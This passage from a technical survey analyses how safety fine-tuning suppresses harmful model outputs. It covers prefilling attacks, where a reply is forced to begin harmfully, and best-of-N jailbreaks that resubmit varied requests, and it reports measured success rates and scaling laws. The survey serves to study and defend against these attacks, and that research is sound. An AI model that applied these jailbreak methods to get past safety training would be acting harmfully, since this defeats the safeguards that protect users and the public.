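*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) applies the exponential tilt to each context separately, so the tilt need not fail in this way. Suppose it multiplies the base model's odds of B by exp(−20) on every prompt. If a context raises the base odds to a million to one in favor of B, the tilted odds are 10⁶ × 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.002, which is a probability of about 0.2%. For B to reach a 50% probability, the context would have to raise the base odds to about 485 million to one.

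With the same numbers, the tilt and the mixture lead to very different rates of B. Suppose the ill-behaved part produces an acceptable reply once in a million times. As ill-behaved context accumulates, the base model comes to resemble that part, and its odds of B level off at about a million to one. The tilt keeps B at 0.2% of replies. But if fine-tuning only multiplied α by exp(−20), another 20/d sentences of ill-behaved context would offset the reduction, and B would appear in almost every reply.

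In the mixture, the penalty applies to one part of the model, and enough evidence for that part outweighs it. The tilt instead penalizes the replies themselves, after the base model has taken the whole prompt into account, so the theorem doesn't show that every tilt with positive residual probability is easy to undo.

Suppression doesn't always carry over from the training prompts, so a trained model may not follow the tilt on unusual prompts. The table gives the residual probability of B when different amounts of suppression carry over to a new prompt.

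| Base odds of B on the prompt | exp(−20) carries over | exp(−10) carries over | exp(−5) carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 to 1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.67% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.21% | 97.8% | 99.99% |

A model can pass every test on ordinary prompts in the right-hand column's first row and still fail almost always in its last.

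*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that suppression is unlikely to carry over well to prompts unlike those used in training. It argues that safety training makes existing refusal patterns more probable without removing the ability to produce harmful text, so unfamiliar attacks can bring that text back. The paper bases this on an analogy with research on reasoning, where reinforcement learning seems mostly to change how often a model uses abilities it already has. It doesn't measure how much suppression survives on new prompts.

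The Llama 2 results also fit poor generalization better than a uniform tilt. Given ill-behaved context, the pretrained model usually produced a mixture of bad and irrelevant replies, so its odds of a bad reply were probably far below 485 million to one. If the chat model had multiplied those odds by exp(−20), about 1/485 million, its replies should have stayed good. Measuring both models' odds on the same prompts would test this directly.

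### A bound from the number of harmful answers

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion without assuming a mixture. They split a prompt into a concept (what the user wants to know about) and a query (how the user asks). An attacker may change the query but not the concept. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that harmful answers remain possible after safety training.

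For one harmful concept, let n be the number of possible answers and h the number of harmful ones. A model counts as jailbroken if its harmful answers have a total probability of at least θ. The attacker can move the model's answer probabilities toward that region by a distance of up to δ. The chance that the attacker succeeds is then at least

1 − G [ 1 − Φ(a) ],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a is roughly

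[ h − 1 − (n − 1)θ ] / √( (n − 1)θ(1 − θ) ) + √(n − 1) δ.

G measures how strongly training concentrates models in the region that is safe even from this attacker. It is the highest density of trained models in that region, relative to a uniform distribution over all possible sets of answer probabilities.

With n = 1,001, h = 501 and θ = 0.01, the first term of a is about 156, so Φ(a) is almost exactly 1. About half of the possible answers are harmful, so a model chosen uniformly at random would almost never assign them less than 1% of the total probability. The bound is therefore close to 1 unless G is extremely large.

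But safety training is meant to make G large. If training always produced the same model, and that model was safe from the attacker, G would be infinite and the bound would give no information. If that model were within distance δ of the harmful region, the attack would succeed by assumption. The theorem takes the crucial quantity, δ, as given. If a tilt multiplies the weight of every harmful output by exp(−20), a query could raise the total probability of harmful outputs above 0.2% only by raising their odds under the base model above a million to one.

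Su and colleagues blame the KL penalty for keeping harmful answers possible. Softmax would keep them possible even without the penalty, but the choice of reference distribution still affects how likely they are. Su and colleagues propose comparing the trained model's reply to a harmful prompt x with the base model's reply to a safer version, x′. The new target is proportional to p(y|x′) exp(r(x,y)/β). Harmful answers usually start with lower odds under this target, but they keep positive probability.

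The researchers tested the change with DPO. Average attack success over eleven kinds of test fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on the HarmBench benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on AdvBench. A general measure of helpfulness fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6, but stayed above the model's score of 6.3 before preference training. If the tilt's factor is anywhere near exp(−20), the remaining attack success is far too high for full support alone to explain.

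### Answers that have already begun

Let a reply consist of an opening a and a continuation z. Once the opening is in place, the tilted model's probability for the continuation is

t(z|x,a) = p(z|x,a) exp(λ r(x,a,z)) / Σ p(z′|x,a) exp(λ r(x,a,z′)),

where the sum runs over all continuations z′. Suppose every continuation of this opening has the same score, −c. Then exp(−λc) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

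t(z|x,a) = p(z|x,a).

After the opening, the tilted model continues exactly as the base model would, however large λ is. The penalty makes the opening rare but doesn't affect what follows. The mixture fails for the same reason. Once the context has made the ill-behaved part nearly certain, a penalty on that part no longer favors some replies over others.

The cancellation depends on how the score treats a reply that starts badly and then recovers. Suppose a user asks for an insulting poem about a colleague, and the base model refuses from the start 30% of the time and begins to comply the other 70%. After a compliant opening, it finishes the insult 99% of the time and breaks off and declines the other 1%. The table compares two scores at λ = 20. One gives −1 to every reply with a compliant opening, and the other gives −1 only to finished insults. All other replies score 0.

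| | Base model | Compliant openings score −1 | Finished insults score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply begins to comply | 70% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3% |
| Reply is a finished insult | 69.3% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Insult is finished, given a compliant opening | 99% | 99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Tests of complete replies to this prompt would show almost no insults from either model. But if the reply is forced to begin with a compliant opening, the model in the middle column finishes the insult 99% of the time, while the one in the last column almost always declines. So a KL penalty doesn't by itself make suppression shallow. An exact tilt recovers from a bad start whenever the score rewards recovery and the base model gives it some probability.

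### Measurements of shallow safety training

In practice, safety training resembles the middle column. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared how chat models and their base models predicted each token of harmful answers to 330 requests. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the KL divergence between the two was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

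Changing the opening of a model's response is enough to make the model look safe. The Llama chat model began its response with one of two stock refusals on 96.1% of the harmful requests. Giving the base model a refusal opening reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The base model had already learned to continue a refusal once one had begun.

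The Llama chat model gave no harmful answers to the requests under normal conditions. When its response began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With the first forty tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time. These rates alone don't show whether it had reverted exactly to the base model's behavior, because a base model might also abandon some of the harmful answers.

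Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example refusals don't usually start with a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

Young (2026) shows in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that the gradient of expected harm used in training depends, at each position, on how the choice of the next token changes the harm expected from the finished reply. The gradient is zero beyond the point where the outcome is certain, which Young calls the harm horizon. Razin, Zhou and colleagues prove a similar result for whole prompts in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. If a model's replies to a prompt all receive nearly the same reward, the expected gradient for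 that prompt nearly vanishes, even if the reward is low.

Young measures each position's influence by the average variance in expected harm that its token choice creates. These variances add up to the total variance of harm. In the poem example, harm is 1 for a finished insult and 0 otherwise, so the total variance under the base model is 0.693 × 0.307 ≈ 0.213. The choice of opening accounts for 0.206 of this, or 97%. The later choice between finishing and declining accounts for only 0.007, an amount that shrinks further as compliant openings become rare.

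Young concludes from this that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however good the optimization. That is too strong when the opening doesn't fully determine the outcome. In the last column of the table, the standard objective's exact optimum recovers almost every time. Young's result about the distance from the base model at each position also holds only for small λ. The gradient analysis still explains why ordinary training would struggle to reach the exact optimum.

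*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a second explanation, which also covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts its later tokens well, so training on them changes little. When a model assigns probability q to the correct next token, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to that token's raw score has size 1 − q, which shrinks to 0 as q approaches 1.

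Their theorem assumes that q is close to 1 for all later tokens. In two Llama base models, measured q rose sharply after the first few tokens but then settled at around 0.5. This leaves 1 − q also at around 0.5, so the effect weakens the training signal on later tokens but doesn't remove it. The researchers present the measurement as support for a weaker version of their assumption.

### What remains at later positions

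If the cancellation were exact, the KL divergence between the chat and base models would be zero after the opening of the reply. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from about 1.8 nats per token early in the reply to about 0.5 by the twentieth token. The remaining divergence is too large to ignore because it adds up quickly over a long answer.

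To see whether the later changes concern safety, which the divergence doesn't show, Bach and colleagues looked at which tokens the base model still favored more than the chat model did. Most were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, and few had anything to do with harmful content. They interpret these tokens as a sign of incomplete safety training. However, each model's probabilities sum to one, so the base model must favor some tokens whenever the two models differ, and the number of such tokens isn't by itself evidence of a safety problem.

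In a more informative intervention, they lowered the raw score of each token the base model favored as the chat model wrote, in proportion to the gap between the two models' scores. This exaggerates the difference between the models, much as guidance does with two predictions. When the response began with the first four tokens of a harmful answer, the intervention reduced harmful continuations from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most measures of general ability changed by no more than two points.

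Safety training had evidently left a usable difference between the chat model and the base model beyond the first four tokens. This difference favored safer answers but was too weak to prevent most harmful ones. If the chat model had reverted completely to the base model after the opening, the gap would have been zero and the intervention would have had no effect. Because the intervention began at the fifth token, it gives less information about positions much further into an answer.

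### Teaching a model to recover

The poem example suggests a repair: including bad openings in training and rewarding the model for recovering from them. Qi and colleagues did this by fine-tuning the Llama 2 7B chat model on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included ordinary instructions, paired with the model's original replies, to preserve its other behavior.

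| Tokens of a harmful answer already in place | Harmful continuations before repair | Harmful continuations after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The repair also increased the KL divergence from the base model at later positions. Across six tests of general ability, the largest loss was 2.3 points, on instruction following. Resistance to optimized prompts improved less. Their success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of requests. The repaired model remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples.

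Young shows that such a repair is an exponential tilt applied after each opening. Beyond the harm horizon, the best model under Young's objective adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that the next token begins a recovery. If the base model gives such tokens a probability of 0.1%, adding 7 to the log-odds raises it to 52%. The objective can also give later positions less weight. If the added amount shrinks by 2% per token, it falls to 0.95 by the hundredth token, where the probability of recovery is only 0.26%. Keeping the full amount at every position protects later positions better but moves the model further from the base model.

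The protection also depends on where the harmful text appears. Lyu and colleagues found that, after a repair like the one by Qi and colleagues, the model continued harmful text 4–21% of the time when it opened an answer and 18–34% of the time when it appeared later. Training the model to recover at any position lowered the rate for later text to 3–6% and left the rate for openings almost unchanged.

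Results also vary between models. Bach and colleagues trained an effect similar to their intervention into the weights of four chat models, then tested them with longer harmful openings.

| Model | Harmful continuations before | Harmful continuations after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

General ability stayed within about 1.5 points on every test. The repair by Qi and colleagues did almost as well on Llama 2 in the same comparison, with a rate of 0.8%. But Llama 2 was the easiest case, and the rates for the three newer models are far higher than a tilt with a factor of exp(−20) would leave if recovery scored well.

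Models that reason before answering can decide whether to help after the first few tokens. The repaired Qwen 3 answered 321 of 384 harmful requests safely, and 196 of those answers included explicit reasoning about safety, up from 9 before the repair. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to help. The divergence this training causes is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. We would expect this pattern from the cancellation if the decision largely determines how the reply will score.

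*SAVeR²*, by contrast, reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety data, while it stays low on general data. Fine-tuning therefore does not have to produce shallow suppression. But divergence measures only how much the outputs changed, so only tests that start with harmful text already in the context can show whether a model would return to safe behavior.

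## Whether jailbreak rates under repeated attempts fit the predictions

Besides looking for a better prompt, a user who wants a suppressed behavior can resubmit a refused request, unchanged or with small random variations, until an attempt succeeds. Researchers measure how well this works with the attack success rate at N, the share of test requests for which at least one of N attempts produces the unwanted behavior. The tilt formula predicts how this share grows with N, so repeated-attempt experiments can test it.

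### What the formula predicts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a given request succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N, which is close to exp(−Np) when p is small. With p = 1%, the chance that every attempt fails is 37% for 100 attempts and 0.004% for 1,000.

A benchmark contains many requests, each with its own p. Suppose that close to zero, the density of requests is C p^(a−1), where C and a are positive constants. A small a means that a large share of the requests have a tiny p. For large N, the average failure rate is then

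∫ C p^(a−1) exp(−Np) dp = C Γ(a) N^(−a),

where Γ(a) is the gamma function, a constant that doesn't depend on N. Failure falls exponentially on each request but only as a power of N on average, because the requests with the smallest p account for more and more of the remaining failures.

The table below uses invented numbers to show the share of requests on which all N attempts fail. In the middle column, p varies across requests between 0 and 10%, with a = 0.5. In the column to its left, every request has p = 3.3%, the average p in the middle column. In the last column, each p is 0.01 times its value in the middle column.

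| N | Every p = 3.3% | p spread from 0 to 10% | Spread, then multiplied by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 71% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 28% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8.9% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁴⁷ | 2.8% | 28% |

The last column shows the effect of a uniform tilt. By the odds formula, a tilt with a score gap of Δ multiplies a small p by about exp(−Δ/β). If this factor, c, is the same for every request, N attempts on the tilted model work as well as cN attempts on the original. On a graph with a logarithmic N axis, the curve moves to the right and keeps its shape, so the exponent a doesn't change. If c were exp(−20), an attacker would need about 485 million times as many attempts for the same success rate.

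If suppression varies from request to request, the exponent can change. Suppose the base model complies with every request half the time, and the tilt lowers the log-odds by an amount that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 nats. The share of requests with p below a small y is then about y^0.2, so a = 0.2. Halving β doubles every reduction and lowers a to 0.1. Each additional attempt then helps the attacker much less, although a few requests have almost no protection.

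A difference in the exponent a between the base and tilted models is therefore evidence of uneven suppression. An unchanged exponent is weaker evidence of uniform suppression, because if c varies by a limited amount and independently of the base rate, it changes the constant C but not a. A changed exponent also doesn't show that the model failed to match the intended tilt, since even an exact tilt suppresses unevenly when the score gap differs between prompts.

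### Exponential for one request, a power law for many

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues attacked several commercial and open models with random variations of harmful requests. They found that the negative logarithm of the attack success rate fell roughly as a power of N, the number of attempts per request. Once most requests have been broken, this logarithm nearly equals the fraction not yet broken. The result was puzzling because the chance of failing on any single request should fall exponentially with N.

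Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data for 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The failure rate did fall exponentially on each request. For most models, the distribution of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, also had a long tail toward zero, which makes the average of these exponentials a power law. They prove that if the density of p behaves like p^(a−1) near zero, the average failure rate after N attempts is proportional to N^(−a). They also prove that, under mild conditions, an exact power law in N requires a density of this form.

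Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its failure rate fell faster than any power of N. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack broke every request within the sampling budget, so there were no requests with a very small p to slow the fall in the average. A tilt with a limited score gap can produce this pattern. If the base model's odds of B never fall below some positive level and the gap never exceeds some size, then p is at least some positive p_min for every request, and the average failure rate can't exceed (1 − p_min)^N. Exact conditioning would have kept the attack's success rate at zero for every N.

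To fit the other models, Schaeffer and colleagues needed a distribution with an adjustable maximum, since even the most vulnerable requests often had a p of only 0.01 or 0.1. A uniform tilt would compress a wide range of base rates into a narrow range like this, but an attack that worked poorly on every request would also produce a narrow range. The commercial models' base versions could distinguish the two explanations, but the comparison didn't include them.

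The exponent also depends on the benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a wide range of difficulty. Testing whether a tilt is uniform therefore requires exponents measured on the same requests with the same attack.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

If the exponent is stable, a short test can predict the result of a long one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with the required power-law shape near zero. They estimate a from n attempts per request and extrapolate with

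failure at N ≈ failure at n × (n/N)^a.

If 20% of requests survive 100 attempts and a = 0.4, for example, about 8% should survive 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on the same 159 HarmBench requests with three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automatic judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, had an average error of 12.04 points. It sets p = 0 for every request with no success in the first 100 attempts, so it predicts that those requests will never succeed. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, the simpler method predicted a success rate of 77.2% at 1,000 attempts and the formula predicted 89.4%. The actual rate was 92.6%.

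The simpler method's large error is direct evidence that many requests with no successes in 100 attempts still had a positive p. It doesn't show that every request had a positive p, because a few requests with p = 0 would hardly affect predictions at this range.

Inverting the formula also gives an estimate of how many attempts an attacker needs. Feng and colleagues predicted that random text variations would take about 466 attempts per request to jailbreak Llama 3.1 8B on 95% of the requests, and the measured number was 484.

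Single-attempt tests can also rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text variations succeeded less often on the first attempt than a model trained to write attacks, but more often by 15 attempts. Feng and colleagues say that risk grows rapidly with the number of attempts, N, when the exponent a is small, but their formula implies the opposite. Cutting the attack's failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many attempts when a = 1, and 100,000 times as many when a = 0.2.

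### An exponent that keeps rising

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that there is a fixed exponent. Biroli describes each request by its effective barrier, −log p, with p averaged over random variations of the request, so a p of 1% gives a barrier of 4.6 nats. In the open models Biroli tested, barriers were approximately normally distributed across requests. This makes requests with extremely small p rarer than under any power law, so the failure rate falls more and more steeply as N grows.

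To check this, Biroli took 400 harmful requests from AdvBench and fitted the distribution of barriers using 100 random variations of each. A separate run then tried 10,000 variations of each request. For the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model, the local exponent, meaning the slope of the failure curve at a given N, kept rising:

| N | Judge: Granite Guardian | Judge: HarmBench classifier |
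|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

Beyond 100 attempts, Biroli's predictions of the failure rate under the Granite judge were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The beta distribution that Feng and colleagues use was off by a factor of 1.9 on the same data.

The two papers disagree less than it appears from these numbers. Feng and colleagues extrapolate over a factor of 10 and measure errors in percentage points of attack success rate. In the GPT-4.1-mini example, their prediction was wrong by only 3.2 points, but the predicted failure rate of 10.6% was 1.4 times the actual 7.4%. Biroli extrapolates over a factor of 100 and compares ratios, which reveals a changing exponent much more clearly. A developer can use either method to estimate whether most requests will be broken, but estimating the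 few that survive a very long attack requires the right shape for the distribution of p near 0.

Biroli's model covers only random variations that an attacker draws independently, not attacks that learn from earlier failures. Even with random variations, the attempts aren't always independent. Several replies to the same variation tend to succeed or fail together, so they jailbreak fewer requests than the same number of replies to different variations.

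If the exponent changes with N, comparing a base model's exponent with a tuned model's at the same N can mislead, because the tuned model may be at an earlier part of the same curve. Comparing the spread of the barriers is a better test. For small p, a uniform tilt adds Δ/β to every barrier, which raises their average but leaves their spread unchanged.

### When failures start to fall exponentially

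Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that failures change from a power law to exponential decay under a strong attack. Without added text, the average failure rate on harmful requests fell roughly as a power of N. When the researchers added text that an algorithm had optimized to get past safety training, it fell as

C N^(−ν) exp(−μN),

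with positive constants C, ν and μ. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* covers models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and two attack algorithms. The change was large for a three-billion-parameter Llama model. A stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even under attack.

Their explanation depends on the safest requests. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, the average follows a power law. If every request has a p of at least p_min, the factor (1 − p_min)^N eventually dominates the decay, so μ is −log(1 − p_min). They conclude that strong attacks give every request a minimum chance of an unsafe reply.

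Biroli offers a different explanation for the exponential part. Any benchmark has a finite number of requests, one of which has the smallest p. Once N exceeds 1/p for that request, it accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, and the curve becomes exponential. Random subsets of Biroli's data behaved this way, and larger subsets followed the whole population's curve up to a higher N.

This would also explain why the exponential part appears under attack, even if attacks affect every request equally. Suppose the hardest of 400 requests has p = 10⁻⁶ without an attack. The exponential part then begins at around a million attempts, far beyond most tests. If an attack multiplies every small p by 10,000, the exponential part begins at around 100 attempts. The attack moves the curve along the N axis, as a uniform tilt does in the opposite direction. To show that strong attacks produce a minimum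 p, researchers would have to add many more requests and find that the exponential part begins at the same N.

### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

Most jailbreak studies test only tuned models, but Biroli also tested the base version of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. This allows a tentative check of whether tuning suppresses all requests equally.

| | Base model | Instruct model |
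|---|---|---|
| Average barrier (nats) | 0.72 | 4.40 |
| Spread of barriers (standard deviation, nats) | 0.32 | 1.76 |
| Requests | 100 | 400 |
| Variations per request × replies per variation | 40 × 20 | 100 × 300 |

The spread is more than five times as large after tuning. Even a uniform tilt would produce part of this increase, because the base model's p is close to one half, where the small-p approximation doesn't hold. The odds formula applies to p/(1 − p), whose logarithm varies more than log p does. Converting the fitted barriers to log-odds gives a spread of roughly 0.7. A strong uniform tilt would preserve that spread, which is far smaller than the measured 1.76.

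If the strength of suppression is unrelated to a request's base odds, the variances add, and suppression must vary with a standard deviation of √(1.76² − 0.7²) ≈ 1.6 nats. On average, suppression lowers the log-odds by about 4.4 nats, which divides the odds by about 80. About one request in six would then have its odds divided by less than 16, and another one in six by more than 400. Even the average is far below the factor of 485 million for an ideal tilt with a score gap of 2 and β = 0.1.

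Biroli added random noise to each request's internal representation, usually tuning the amount for each model so that the median success rate was between 1% and 5%. The two versions in the table received the same amount, so a difference in noise can't explain the gap between them. But on the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model, raising the noise from 0.024 to 0.076 reduced the spread from 1.60 to 0.55. At 0.038, the level in the table, the spread was 0.83, close to what a uniform tilt would give if that model's base version resembled the larger model's. The instruct version of Google's Gemma 2 9B had a spread of 0.69, and Llama 3.1 8B had 1.89.

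So tuning may suppress requests much more evenly in some models than in others. Instruction tuning also usually includes supervised training on example replies, and we have no reason to expect that to produce an exponential tilt. A better test would train one model with a KL penalty at several values of β and measure the barriers of the same requests each time. The tilt formula predicts that each request's log-odds will fall by an amount proportional to 1/β if the reward stays the same.

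Uneven suppression isn't always worse for safety. Biroli points out that, for a given average barrier, a wide spread lets an attacker break more requests in a few attempts, but also means more requests stay blocked after very many attempts. Which effect matters more depends on how harmful the easily broken requests are, and a success rate that counts all requests equally doesn't measure this.

### Curves that flatten

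Defenses can change the shape of the curve more visibly. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama 2 7B and versions of it with additional defenses, using up to 7,200 random variations of each harmful request. The table gives failure rates for the original model and for two of the defenses, labeled RT and CAT in the paper.

| N | Original | With RT | With CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
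| 1,200 | 8.6% | 59.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 3.7% | 46.7% | 80.8% |
| 3,600 | 2.0% | 43.1% | 79.4% |
| 7,200 | 2.0% | 42.0% | 78.0% |

Between 1,200 and 7,200 attempts, the average exponent is about 0.81 for the original model, 0.19 with RT and 0.03 with CAT. Uniform suppression could produce the lower exponents by moving the models back to an earlier, flatter part of the same curve. The flattening is harder to explain this way, because the original model's failure rate had already fallen past 42% to 8.6% by 1,200 attempts, and a shifted copy of that curve would be unlikely to level off at 42%. The RT results look more like a mixture in which training protected some requests strongly and others weakly.

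Some of the flattening may come from how researchers estimate these curves, though. According to Feng and colleagues, the original work on this attack effectively used the simpler method, which misses small values of p. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* used that work's official implementation. If it also used the same estimator, a request that failed in all 7,200 attempts was counted as having p = 0, which would make the end of the curve look flatter than it is. The test may also have used only 50 requests, since the reported success rates at 7,200 attempts are all multiples of 2%.

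The paper's method reduced the jailbreak success rate at 7,200 attempts from 98% to 14% on Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, an existing defense lowered the rate further, to 8%.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

The studies so far repeat attempts at a fixed set of requests, and their long-run results depend on the smallest p. Across many prompts, much of the risk comes from the largest p, which Jones and colleagues forecast.

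The researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts asking about each of 19 dangerous substances, then measured each prompt's probability of producing a particular harmful answer. Let Q(n) be the value that only one in n of these probabilities exceeds. −log Q(n) fell approximately as a power of n, which is a straight line on log-log axes, so they could fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of prompts.

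They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the probabilities after a similar transformation. Their method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the other method. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

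In a smaller experiment closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of the cases where a prompt in the larger set had a probability above 0.5 but none in the small test did. A developer can therefore learn something about future prompts if they resemble the ones tested. The researchers note that attackers may instead adapt their prompts to the model.

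The main experiments pooled two Claude chat models with their two base models. Comparing a chat model with its own base model would be another test of the tilt. A uniform tilt adds the same number of nats to −log Q(n) at every n, as long as Q(n) is small. Since a power law plus a constant isn't a power law, −log Q(n) couldn't follow a power law exactly in both models.

This would be hard to detect. Suppose, for example, that −log Q(n) for the base model falls from 12 nats at n = 100 to 8 at n = 10,000. A power law then predicts 5.3 at n = 1,000,000. A uniform tilt of 10 nats raises these values to 22, 18 and 15.3. A power law fitted to the tilted model's values at the two smaller sizes would predict 14.7 at the largest. Its forecast of Q(n) would be too high by a factor of about 1.8, whereas the average error in the main experiment was a factor of about 50. Forecasts that work well on both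 types of model are therefore compatible with a uniform tilt but provide little evidence for it.

### Judge errors multiply with the number of attempts

All these results rely on an automatic judge to decide which replies are harmful. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, a request that never produces a harmful reply will still be counted as jailbroken after N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f = 0.1%, that probability is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000.

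Biroli checked 500 replies from the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by hand. An estimated 14% of the replies flagged by Granite Guardian were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier. On the 20 hardest requests, Granite flagged about 1.4% of replies, and nearly all of those flags were wrong. At that error rate, a request would be marked as broken 76% of the time after 100 attempts, and almost always after 1,000, even if every reply were safe. Under Granite's labels, this model's failures began to fall exponentially after about 100 attempts, so that part of the curve mostly reflects Granite's mistakes. In Biroli's fitted curve for the HarmBench labels, the exponential fall begins at around 20,000 attempts.

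Judges also miss harmful replies. Of 96 hand-checked replies that both judges had passed, 3 were harmful. If the same share held for all 3.8 million such replies, the judges missed about 120,000 harmful ones, roughly four times as many as they caught between them. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on three replies, but it shows that a stricter judge doesn't necessarily give a more accurate figure.

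A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks that used languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword check, but only 2.7% according to a Qwen3 model that followed detailed scoring instructions.

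In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 replies to each request without changing its wording. The success rate was 100% by the keyword check and 50% when Qwen3 judged the replies. If every request had the same p, the 50% figure would imply a p of about 0.7%. But the same figure would arise if no reply was harmful and Qwen3 wrongly flagged 0.7% of them. They interpret their results as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". Any model with full support should behave this way, but confirming it from these data would require checking the flagged replies by hand.

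The models in these repeated-attempt studies are also small or old by late-2026 standards, so their jailbreak rates aren't reliable estimates for current commercial systems.

### How much zero successes can prove

When every attempt fails, the natural estimate of p is zero, but the data also fit a range of positive values. The usual 95% upper limit is the p at which n attempts would all fail 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

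p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ (log 20)/n ≈ 3/n.

A request that draws no harmful reply in 7,200 attempts could therefore still have a p of about 0.0004, which would produce roughly 400,000 harmful replies in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion attempts without a single harmful reply.

No number of failed attempts can show that p is exactly zero. Even a billion attempts would have only a 2% chance of distinguishing exact conditioning from the earlier tilt, which had a score gap of 2 and β = 0.1.

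The limit of 3/n also needs care when a test covers many requests. In Biroli's run of 10,000 attempts per request on the smaller Qwen2.5 model, 39 of the 400 requests never produced a reply that both judges flagged. The limit for any one request chosen in advance would be 0.0003, but if all 400 had a p of exactly 0.0003, about 20 would still show no successes by chance. Pooling the 39 requests to claim 390,000 attempts without a success would be worse, because they were selected for having no successes.

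The choice of requests also limits what a test can show. If a tester draws 400 requests at random and none succeeds in jailbreaking the model within N attempts, then with 95% confidence at most 3/400, or 0.75%, of requests from the same source would succeed within N attempts. This bound doesn't apply to prompts from a different source, such as those an attacker writes after studying the model's refusals.

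## Whether a suppressed behavior returns after further training

Repeated attempts to elicit a suppressed behavior don't change a model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, either to teach it something new or to bring back what its developer suppressed.

The tilt formula covers one such case, in which the further training is itself penalized fine-tuning and the suppressed model serves as the new reference. If the first stage used score r₁ and coefficient β₁, and the second uses r₂ and β₂, repeating the derivation gives a final distribution proportional to

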